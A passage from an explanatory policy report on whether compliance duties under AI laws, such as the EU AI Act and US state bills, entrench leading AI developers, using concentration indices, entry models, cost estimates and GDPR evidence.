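# How compliance infrastructure for AI regulation can entrench leading developers

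## What AI rules require firms to build, and how concentrated the market already is

Compliance infrastructure is the set of registers, records, tests, audits and approval procedures that a rule obliges firms to build, join or pay for. AI laws now require a good deal of it, for purposes ranging from protecting authors' rights to preventing catastrophic accidents. Some critics object that it favours the leading developers, the few firms that train the most capable AI models, because newcomers find it harder to pay for. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, a short opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a US free-market think tank, describes the result as "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats" but offers no data. Checking this claim requires a list of what the rules demand and an estimate of how concentrated the industry would be without them.

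Suppose two developers are about to release general-purpose AI models in the European Union. One has 80 employees and no other product, while the other has several thousand employees, an established cloud business and a legal department. The EU's AI Act gives them much the same duties. Each must write technical documentation, prepare information for firms that will build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If the computing power used to train both models exceeds a threshold set by the law, each developer must also notify the European Commission, test its model against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the serious risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The large developer can assign most of this work to existing staff, but the small one has to hire people or take engineers off the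 model.

### Three layers of compliance infrastructure

The duties on that list attach to different things: the data, the records that accompany it, and the model itself.

The data layer covers what goes into a model. It includes registers of training data, opt-out registers (lists of works whose owners have refused to let AI developers train on them) and payments to owners who agree. The AI Act's public summary of training content is a current example.

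The record layer covers information that travels with data and outputs. Much of it is provenance metadata, machine-readable records of where data or content came from and what others may do with it. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require providers to embed such metadata in the files their systems generate. The layer also includes the paperwork that a model's supplier passes to deployers, firms that build on or use another firm's model.

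The model layer covers the trained system. It includes registration, safety tests, audits by independent evaluators (outside bodies that test a model or audit its developer) and, in some proposals, official permission to train or release a model. At this layer, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to notify the Commission and test those models, but it does not make them wait for permission.

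The word "licence" has unrelated meanings in two of these layers. In the data layer, a copyright licence is a rights holder's permission to use a work, usually for a fee. Many writers also use "licensing" for model approval, which is permission from a regulator or authorised body to train or release a model. The two raise different competition problems, because a developer that cannot afford one publisher's archive may find other text to train on, but a developer that needs an approval cannot apply to another regulator.

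### Barriers to entry, entrenchment and how to measure concentration

A barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that a newcomer must overcome before it can compete. The economist George Stigler defined it more narrowly, as a cost that entrants bear and established firms do not. A testing duty that applies to every developer is a barrier in the broad sense but may not be one in Stigler's. The broad sense is more useful for analyzing compliance, because the same duty can burden firms unequally. This happens mainly through fixed costs, which do not grow in proportion to a firm's sales, so a large firm can spread them over more revenue.

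Entrenchment is a lasting increase in the advantage of firms already in a market, beyond what better products would give them. A developer does not become entrenched by winning customers with the best available model, or by gaining a lead that disappears within six months.

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in per cent:

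HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would have the same score. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this makes very different markets comparable. For example, if five firms hold 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 2,800, equivalent to about 3.6 equal firms. If a costly rule then drives out the three small firms and the two large ones gain 15 points each, their shares become 55 and 45 per cent, and the index rises to 5,050, equivalent to about two equal firms.

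US antitrust agencies currently treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. From 2010 to 2023 the threshold was 2,500, and the change restored an older threshold, according to *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of how measurement choices affect findings of concentration. Some recent work on AI still uses the 2010 bands. Under any threshold, a high score can mean that efficient firms won customers fairly. Akimitsu cites a line of economists who warn against inferring market power directly from concentration.

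### Why AI markets concentrate without regulation

Several features of the AI business, most importantly scale, favour large firms before any regulator acts. A foundation model is a large model that firms can adapt to many uses. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide its cost into a very large fixed cost of initial training, a smaller fixed cost of adapting it to each field, and a low cost of answering each query. They cite an estimate that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. That comes to $13 per customer with 10 million customers, and $1.30 with 100 million. One model can also serve programmers, travel agents and hospitals, so a firm can recover the training cost from all of these markets, which economists call an economy of scope.

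Spending has grown a great deal since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. That figure covers much more than one training run, but it gives an idea of the budget a new rival would have to match.

User data can add to the advantage. People who use a deployed system generate queries, corrections and ratings. The developer uses these to improve the system, which then attracts more users. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, argues that the effect is strongest for firms that combine such feedback with data from other products, as Google can with search and YouTube. She also reports the counterarguments that rivals can find substitutes for much of this data, that extra data may bring diminishing returns, and that many people use more than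 one service. It is still unclear how far feedback locks in a lead in language models.

Network effects, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join, are weaker in AI than in social media because the quality of a chatbot's answer does not depend on whether the user's friends have accounts. They can still arise indirectly when programmers write tools for the most popular product and those tools attract more customers. The table of competition risks in the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* lists network effects under applications but not under the underlying models.

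Switching costs also arise mostly in applications. A company that has written its prompts, tests and security reviews around one model must redo some of that work to change supplier, and the OECD expects switching costs to rise as AI agents become more deeply embedded in firms' computer systems. Switching appears easier on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to whichever model a programmer selects. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, took first place there by number of requests in August 2026, after Google had held it for 51 weeks, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). But programmers who use such a platform have chosen to keep switching easy, so their behaviour is a poor guide to that of a bank or a hospital.

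The last feature is control of the cloud and of distribution. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies, some of which sell competing models. The owners of operating systems, search engines and office software can also make their own assistant the default for customers. Developers without a cloud business can similarly use their control of models to gain an advantage in applications. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes model providers that build or buy applications and so compete with the startups that pay them for access. However, Epoch AI also estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half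 of the world's total at the end of 2025, so a well-funded newcomer may still find capacity to rent.

Two papers from 2024 considered these forces together but disagreed about where the danger lay. Korinek and Vipra described a fiercely competitive market that might concentrate later. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear technical lead and OpenAI had most of the sales. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered running costs. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. They worried that the spending required kept growing, since the compute in frontier models had risen about fourfold a year for 15 years.

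In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) drew on innovation economics to ask whether a firm can keep control of the knowledge its inventions produce, and whether rivals need complementary assets, such as specialised infrastructure, that established firms can ration. They expected an oligopoly and saw control of those assets as a main reason for it. They suggested that this outcome might be avoided if governments arranged shared access to the assets, or if a "rogue" technology giant gave its models away to weaken the others.

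Something like the rogue giant has since appeared, though not quite in the form imagined. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The strongest open-weight model at the time came from Moonshot, a Chinese startup.

### Concentration among developers in 2026

The OECD found 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and 453 active models, up from 22. The number of developers on what it calls the economic frontier, where no rival offers the same quality for less money, has risen from 2 to 8 in three years, and a place on this frontier typically lasts only a few months. The frontier includes cheap models of middling quality, so eight is not the number of firms with the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names a smaller group, OpenAI,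 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, as the developers with the most compute, with the caveat that its coverage so far is of US firms.

Estimates of the HHI differ by a factor of eight, mainly because they measure different things. Akimitsu finds a very low index for the number of frontier models each organisation produced, and a low one for traffic on OpenRouter. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the market for running language models, calculates an HHI of 2,086 for the first quarter of 2026, with OpenAI at 34% and the top four firms at 81%. It labels this "moderately concentrated", which was correct under the 2010 bands, but the current bands classify the market as highly concentrated.

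The market looks most concentrated when measured by revenue. In May 2026, Hwang reported for DigitalToday, a Korean news outlet, that Anthropic and OpenAI took 89% of the roughly $80 billion in annualised revenue of 34 leading AI startups. The data came from The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. Even if the two firms split that share equally, the index for this group is at least 2 × 44.5², or about 3,960.

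| What the index measures | Date | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models produced, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 | Akimitsu |
| Usage on OpenRouter | July 2026 | about 1,150 | 9 | Akimitsu |
| Market for running language models | early 2026 | 2,086 | 5 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| Revenue of 34 AI startups | May 2026 | at least 3,960 | at most 2.5 | calculated from Hwang |

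These are all imperfect measures of the market for advanced models. The OpenRouter figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, and the revenue figure leaves out Google and Microsoft, so it overstates the share of the two leaders. Revenue is still the most relevant to entrenchment, because it pays for the next round of training. According to Epoch AI, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year by August. Together, these measures suggest that many firms can now build a good model but very few earn much from one.

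The trend also depends on the measure. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, the index falls from 4,558 in early 2023 to its 2026 level as OpenAI's share drops from 65%. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which counts business relationships across the whole industry, finds that concentration rises up to June 2026 even as the number of companies grows.

Open-weight models are the main check on the leading developers. A firm that downloads one can enter the market for applications without paying for initial training, and the leaders cannot charge much more than their extra quality is worth. The strength of this check depends on how far behind the open models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of the best open models on December 3, 2026 and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached them. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind,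 and Amazon's Ergo, the best open model from the United States, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months between January and May.

Those averages probably make the open models look somewhat better than they are. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka adds that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Matching closed models in quality also does not guarantee customers. In a 2026 developer survey by Mozilla and SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones,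 a gap Mozilla attributes to tooling.

### What counts as an effect of regulation

An industry with these features would probably have few large firms under any rules. Showing that compliance infrastructure entrenches them therefore requires evidence that a rule makes the market more concentrated than it would otherwise be, and that the increase lasts. A concentrated market and a long list of duties are not enough evidence. A rule could also reduce concentration, for instance if a shared public register spared small developers a search that only large ones can afford.

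The test is harder to apply than it looks because the market was already changing. The concentration index in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* fell by about 200 points in the year to early 2026, to 2,086. If a new rule had then taken effect and the index had stayed at that level for another year, a before-and-after comparison would show no change, even though the index might have fallen to about 1,880 without the rule. Revenue could lead to the opposite mistake. The combined share of Anthropic and OpenAI was already rising, so a further rise after a new law might have nothing to do with it. The 2026 figures are not an unregulated baseline either, since parts of the AI Act and China's labelling rules already applied. Comparing firms that a rule covers with similar firms that it does not, over the same months, would give better evidence.

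## How a fixed compliance cost affects large and small firms

A fixed compliance cost, such as the cost of writing a safety plan, takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large firm's. The R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent* gives the example of a $2 million burden, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a firm that earns $1 billion and 20% for a startup that earns $10 million. The example assumes that both firms must spend the same amount, but the larger firm usually has more products and customers to cover, which narrows the gap.

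Whether a firm can afford the cost depends on its profit margin. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) simulates a startup with revenue of $2 million and a "tech giant" with revenue of $20 million. Both keep 40% of revenue as gross profit, spend 12% on other expenses and pay compliance costs of 5% of revenue plus a fixed $200,000. When the fixed part triples to $600,000, the startup's operating margin falls from 13% to −7%, while the larger firm's falls from 22% to 20%. These results follow arithmetically from the assumed numbers, because the extra $400,000 equals 20% of the startup's revenue and 2% of the larger firm's. The startup's fixed compliance costs are also high to begin with, at 10% of revenue.

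Many AI startups lose money for years with their investors' support, so a negative margin alone does not force them out of the market. Investors want to know whether later profits will cover the cost of entry, including compliance.

### How a fixed cost limits the number of firms

We can answer that question with the Cournot model, a standard model of competition among a few firms. In this model, firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given. Suppose the price is P = a − bQ, where Q is total sales, a is the price at which nobody buys, and b measures how quickly the price falls as sales grow. Each of the N firms has a running cost of c per unit.

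A firm that sells q units expands until one more unit would add no profit, which happens when a − bQ − bq = c. Because the firms are identical, Q = Nq, so each sells q = (a − c)/(b(N + 1)). Its margin on each unit is P − c = bq. Its profit before fixed costs is therefore bq², or:

π(N) = (a − c)² / (b(N + 1)²)

To enter, a firm must also pay K, the ordinary cost of entry, such as training a model or building a product, and F, the compliance cost over the same period. Firms keep entering until π(N) has fallen to K + F, which gives:

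N + 1 = (a − c) / √(b(K + F))

Compliance multiplies N + 1 by 1/√(1 + F/K), compared with a market without the rule. Demand and running costs cancel out, so the proportional effect depends only on F/K.

For a frontier model, K might be $1 billion and F $20 million, which lowers N + 1 by about 1%. For a modest model or an application, K and F might both be $5 million, which lowers N + 1 by about 29%. If each market had room for 9.5 firms before the rule, nine would have entered each. After the rule, nine would still enter the frontier market, but only six would enter the smaller one. With equal shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in the smaller market would rise from about 1,110 to 1,670, and the firms' margin over running cost would rise by 43%. It would take a compliance cost of about $235 million to lower N + 1 by a tenth at the frontier, compared with about $1.2 million in the smaller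 market. So the same rule can shut out modest developers and deployers while hardly affecting entry at the frontier.

The formula describes where a market eventually settles. After a new rule takes effect, firms that have already paid K will stay as long as their income covers the continuing cost of compliance. The first effect may therefore be that new firms don't enter, which a count of existing developers would not show.

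The model also leaves out delay, uncertainty, liability and the scarcity of staff. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimated that implementing one technical standard under the EU AI Act takes 6 to 12 months, with about 35 standards planned. The EU has since postponed the related duties. A firm with a single product earns nothing from that product while the firm waits for approval or rewrites its procedures, whereas a large firm has other income.

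Uncertainty can be just as expensive. Wu and Liu are executives of PerceptIn, a startup that deployed autonomous vehicles. For a pilot project in a European city, officials asked the company for a plan covering 40 risk scenarios. PerceptIn had budgeted 20 days of staff time and $10,000 but spent 400 days and $200,000 because each answer led to further questions. A January 2026 opinion piece in Fortune compared the same $10,000 with PerceptIn's average compliance cost of $344,000 per project and attributed the difference to American AI rules, but the cases Wu and Liu describe were in China, Europe and Japan. Those cases also involved vehicles moving among people, so they are a poor guide to what a language model developer would pay.

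Liability can grow with the size of a project instead of acting as a fixed cost. Rinehart (2025) reports in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* that a draft of New York's RAISE Act set fines at 5% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and up to 15% for later ones. The cost of the legal advice needed to avoid such fines may not grow with the project. Staff shortages are harder on small developers. If the leading developers employ most of the people who can test a model for dangerous abilities, a newcomer has to outbid them for staff or wait to hire.

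### How a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money

An established firm can profit from a costly rule if the rule hurts its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out rivals and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs requires no initial loss. Rivals with higher costs cut their output quickly, so the large firm can raise its price or market share at once, even if no rival leaves. Their examples include product standards, other regulations, and bidding up the price of an input that rivals need, a tactic that could apply to copyrighted text.

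Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that take the market price as given. The dominant firm faces what economists call residual demand, the demand left over after the fringe has sold its output. When a rule raises the fringe's unit costs, the fringe sells less and residual demand rises, so the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. It gains if this price increase is larger than the increase in its own average cost. In symbols, the condition is:

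ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)εₛ))

Here ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and ΔMC is the increase in the fringe's cost of supplying one more unit. The dominant firm's market share is σ. The elasticities ε and εₛ are the percentages by which demand and the fringe's supply respond to a 1% change in price.

Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2. The right-hand side is then 0.44, so if a rule adds 10 cents to the fringe's unit cost, the dominant firm gains as long as its own average cost rises by less than 4.4 cents. Demand is more elastic if customers can easily switch to something the rule doesn't cover. If ε is 5, the limit falls to 1.4 cents.

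This condition fits costs that grow with output, such as a fee per user or a check on every answer. But a safety plan costs the same at any level of output and does not change the fringe's unit cost. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*, showed that a firm can also gain from a higher fixed cost, even if its own costs rise by as much as its rivals' or more. They treat compliance as a typical fixed cost.

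In a Cournot model with N firms, suppose each firm's profit before fixed costs is $3,600 million divided by (N + 1)². Three firms would each make $225 million and two would each make $400 million. If the fixed cost is $200 million, three firms enter and keep $25 million each, while a fourth would lose money. A new rule then adds $25 million to every firm's fixed cost. All three would now only break even, and Hviid and Olczak assume that a firm in this position leaves. The two that remain keep $175 million each, seven times as much as before. Even if the rule had cost one of them $100 million, four times what it cost the others, that firm would still keep more than it did before the rule.

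The gain arises because a whole firm exits, which the formula for N + 1 doesn't show because it treats the number of firms as continuous. This also qualifies the reassuring result for the frontier. Where only a few firms can survive, a compliance cost that is small relative to K can still drive out one that was already close to breaking even.

Hviid and Olczak's result holds in most standard models of markets with few firms, but it rests on assumptions that may fail in AI. A firm must be able to avoid the fixed cost by leaving the market. It can avoid paying for next year's audit this way, but it can't recover what it has already spent on a training run. Rivals must also believe that the firm that raised the fixed cost will stay in the market. This is plausible for a developer with a profitable cloud business, but less so for one that depends on its next round of investment. A firm may also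 gain from a rule it did not seek.

### Evidence from US firms of different sizes

Critics often say that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic tested this across the whole economy in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023). They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each related to regulation and combined the ratings with 2002 to 2014 pay data from about 1.2 million workplaces. The average firm spent between 1.34% and 3.33% of its wage bill on regulatory work, depending on how broadly they defined it.

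The share of wages that firms spent on compliance rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell. At firms of about that size, the share was 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. These figures imply that the share was about 25% higher at the largest firms than at the smallest.

Trebbi and colleagues link the fall among large firms to fixed costs, because large firms can give the work to dedicated specialists. They link the rise among small firms to rules that exempt small businesses or impose lighter requirements on them. They find no sign that differences in enforcement explain the pattern. By analogy, an AI developer with several hundred employees could be in the worst position, too big for the exemptions and too small to run a compliance department cheaply.

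But the study covers only existing firms, so its wage data leave out founders who gave up after reading the rules. The study also does not separate the one-off cost of setting up a compliance system, which matters most to a newcomer, from yearly costs. It is good evidence about the burden on established businesses but much weaker evidence about barriers to entry.

### What AI rules are estimated to cost

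The best-known estimate for AI comes from a study by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies for the European Commission before it proposed the AI Act in 2021. The study estimated compliance costs of up to 17% for high-risk AI systems, those used for sensitive purposes such as grading students. Wu and Liu give the underlying amounts as €29,277 a year for a product that costs €170,000 to develop.

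In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Mueller, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry US think tank, used the study to predict that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. Correcting this alone would reduce the €31 billion estimate to about €3 billion. CEPS added that the 17% applied only to firms that did not already meet any of the requirements.

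Estimates also differed on the cost of the quality management system, the set of procedures a provider of high-risk AI uses to control its own work. CEPS put the cost of a new one at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. Mueller reported up to €400,000 for a small firm, but CEPS thought he had added together its highest figures. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures, and said that including it was misleading.

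CEPS was right about the €31 billion, but the Commission's objection is weaker for new firms, which are less likely to have a quality system. If such a firm spends €170,000 on its product and €193,000 to €330,000 on the quality system, F exceeds K, and the Cournot formula predicts that N + 1 would fall by 32% to 42%. That overstates the effect, because entering a market costs more than developing one product and the firm can reuse the quality system for its next product. Still, the estimate suggests that the risk to small firms is much greater in high-risk applications than in frontier models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) still cites both of the disputed figures, the 17% and the €400,000.

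The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what developers of large models would spend to comply with a strict European Parliament draft of the Act. The Future Society, an advocacy group that wanted binding rules, assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, documentation, a quality system and two rounds of external evaluation. The total comes to about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶. The larger model requires 33 times the investment, so compliance falls from 1.34% of the investment to 0.07%.

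Those percentages are probably too low for a small developer. The Future Society counted the full price of the chips, though many developers rent them, and assumed every developer spends €41 million a year on staff, based on OpenAI's spending in 2022. With a staff budget of €5 million, the share for the smaller model would be about 3.4%. Even so, N + 1 would fall by less than 2%.

The American estimates are less solid. For a proposed federal reporting rule, the government expected 5,000 hours of work a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Industry groups called this far too low. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) used three language models to estimate the first-year work for one company and got estimates of 280 to 1,140 hours. That spread suggests the method is closer to an informed guess than a measurement. He used the same method for the draft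 RAISE Act. At $395 an hour, the highest rate he quotes for outside contractors, the work in his top estimate for that bill would cost $1.1 million, about 1% of the $100 million training cost at which the draft applied.

Rinehart also shows why small deployers may pay more for the same work. California's official estimate for a privacy risk assessment assumes 120 hours at an average in-house rate of $56.40, or $6,768. A small business that hires a consultant at $148 an hour would pay $17,760 for the same hours. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (Rinehart, 2025), which again uses language models, estimates that a broader California bill on automated decisions would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade.

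| Rule or proposal | Who would pay | Estimated cost | Year of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, quality system | Provider of high-risk AI without one | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | 2021 | CEPS |
| European Parliament draft for general-purpose models | Developer of a large model | about €0.8–1.4 million per model | 2023 | The Future Society |
| New York RAISE Act, draft | Frontier developer | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, then 280–1,600 a year | 2025 | Rinehart |
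| California bill on automated decisions | Mostly deployers | $2–6 million over ten years | 2025 | Rinehart |

No comparable estimate appears to exist for the EU's final Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

Training costs are far larger than any of these figures. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, puts the cost of a frontier training programme in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. The Future Society's highest estimate is about 0.3% of a $500 million training cost. Even if compliance cost 50 times that estimate, N + 1 would fall by only about 7%.

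A fixed compliance cost is shrinking relative to training costs for frontier models and growing relative to them for models behind the frontier. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Meanwhile, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a model that needs $40 million of compute today would need $5 million in two years. A compliance cost of $1 million would rise from 2.5% to 20% of that amount if the rule still applied to models of that ability.

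### How differing state laws multiply the cost

Each estimate above covers a single rule, but a firm that sells across the United States may face many. According to Fortune, states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted at least 145. A company that sells a hiring tool may have to keep records for four years and test for bias in California, prepare impact assessments under Colorado's law, and commission an independent bias audit in New York City. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, estimates that California's privacy and cybersecurity rules alone cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year.

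How much work the laws have in common matters more than how many laws there are. Suppose that entering a market costs $5 million and complying with one state's law costs $200,000. If ten states accept the same documents, the total compliance cost, F, stays close to $200,000, and N + 1, where N is the number of firms, falls by about 2%. If each state requires separate work, F reaches $2 million and N + 1 falls by about 15%. A startup can avoid some of this cost by selling in fewer states, but it then loses customers to rivals that serve the whole country.

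Frontier developers face less duplication than makers of hiring tools. IAPP's *The new frontier* says New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to largely align it with California's SB 53, which had passed six months earlier. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found broad overlap among state, EU and voluntary frameworks, which generally call for a safety plan, some public disclosure, and the assessment and reduction of serious risks. It found more differences in details such as how quickly a developer must report an incident.

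Illinois has since added a requirement that large frontier developers undergo an independent audit every year, starting in January 2027. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers will pay for only one audit a year if other states accept the Illinois audit, but if those states write their own audit standards, developers could face the same duplication as makers of hiring tools, though they have much larger budgets.

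### AI that does compliance work

AI may reduce the fixed cost F. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI agents will do a growing share of compliance work. They could run safety tests, search a model for weaknesses, draft transparency reports, follow changes in the law and answer regulators' questions. They could not guard a data centre or shorten a waiting period fixed by law. Some tests also need people, such as those that check whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen.

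The paper proposes an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until software can do most of the compliance work cheaply. In its sample text, a duty starts only once a tool can identify covered models with error rates of at most 1%, at a price of at most $10,000 per model. This clause would limit the cost for every firm under the rule, whereas a compute threshold spares small firms by exempting them. The drawback is that a dangerous capability could emerge before such a tool exists.

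Automating compliance may be harder than Marino and Lane suggest. They imagine one program that inspects an AI system for violations and another that fixes them. The first program would need complete and current information about the system, including data and models from outside suppliers. Verifying that information without direct access is still an open problem. A firm could face penalties if the program wrongly passed its system, so a cautious firm would keep paying people to check.

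If every firm got good tools at the same time, small firms would benefit most. In the market where K and F are both $5 million, a 90% cut in F would reduce the fall in N + 1 from 29% to about 5%. But the leading developers build the models on which the best tools are likely to run, and they can use those models internally before anyone else. If established firms paid $500,000 for compliance while a newcomer still paid $5 million, the newcomer would bear an extra $4.5 million that its rivals did not, which would be a barrier to entry even in Stigler's narrow sense.

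The gap might not last long. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best public closed models by a few months, and a specialist company could use them to build compliance tools for many small clients. Wu and Liu suggest a similar service to spread the cost among startups. The gap would last longer if the leaders kept their strongest models for internal use, or if testing for dangerous abilities required a model too risky to sell widely. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* recommends giving firms that build compliance tools early access to restricted models.

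Its sample clause also requires the tool to be available to all covered firms on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and it suggests that regulators wait until there are several vendors so that no single one can charge too much. These conditions would limit the leaders' price advantage, but a small developer would still be reluctant to give its unreleased model and test results to a tool that a competitor runs.

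## What happened to competition after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires firms that handle the personal data of people in the EU to have a legal basis, such as consent. They must also collect no more data than they need, keep it secure, and let people see, correct or delete it. The GDPR is the most studied precedent for AI rules because it took effect for firms of every size on the same day, May 25, 2018, and researchers could observe many of those firms before and after.

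### Websites dropped suppliers but kept Google

Most websites depend on other companies, called vendors, to sell their advertising space, count their visitors, host their videos or supply their "share" buttons. A visitor's browser contacts each vendor's servers as the page loads, so researchers can use software to list a site's vendors. The GDPR covers these connections because they also pass on personal data, such as the visitor's internet address.

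Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, listed the vendors of 27,303 sites, mostly the 2,000 most visited in each EU country. They made their browser appear to be in France and scanned the sites once just before the GDPR took effect and 13 more times by December 2018. One week after it took effect, the average site had cut its vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. About three quarters of the cuts came in the first few days.

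Small vendors lost proportionally more than large ones. Johnson and colleagues defined a vendor's market share as its share of all connections between sites and vendors. By this measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rose by 17% in the first week, from 146 to 171, which is like going from 68 equal vendors to 58. The index is low because it treats every kind of vendor as part of one market and counts each Google product separately. Together, Google's products made up 28.8% of connections before the GDPR and 31.9% a week later. If Google were counted as one company, it would contribute 829 points to the index before the law and 1,018 after. Concentration fell by 6% among vendors that belonged to neither Google nor Facebook, so the overall increase came from those two companies gaining share relative to other vendors.

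The table gives Johnson and colleagues' results for the four largest types of vendor. Its last column covers sites that used both the leading vendor and a rival before the GDPR and dropped one of the two in the first week.

| Type of vendor | HHI before the GDPR | Change after 1 week | Change after 27 weeks | Leading vendor | How often sites kept the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% | – | – |
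| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% | Google | 98.9% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% | Google | 74.3% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% | Google | 93.5% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% | Facebook | 87.2% |

Google and Facebook gained share in a shrinking market. The proportion of sites that used Google's advertising platform fell from 62.8% to 57.2% in the first week after the GDPR, a smaller drop than its rivals had.

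By the end of 2018 the overall increase in concentration had disappeared. Of the four largest categories, only advertising, which regulators watched most closely, was still more concentrated than before the law. This is a serious objection to treating the GDPR as a case of entrenchment, because entrenchment has to last. But the index overstates the recovery. Sites restored only about a third of the connections they had cut in the first week. Most of the rebound came from connections to vendors they had not used before, so a vendor that lost a customer usually did not win it back that year.

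Weak enforcement may also explain the rebound. Regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites had little reason to stay cautious. Johnson and colleagues later looked at two moments when the pressure rose again: the launch of a revised industry standard for recording consent in autumn 2020, and the French regulator's spring 2021 deadline. Both times, sites cut vendors and concentration increased. This suggests that concentration rises when sites expect enforcement, though it does not show how long the later increases lasted.

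The market for compliance tools also became more concentrated. Sites' use of vendors that specialise in privacy compliance more than doubled by the end of 2018, and the concentration index for that category rose from 3,825 to 5,985. The 5,985 figure is probably too high, because few sites used such vendors and the classification left out newcomers.

### Whether Google was growing anyway

Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the deadline, so they could not measure earlier trends. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020) followed 110,706 sites from May 2017 to November 2018, with 21 snapshots from before the deadline and 12 from after it. It separated sites with EU web addresses from the rest.

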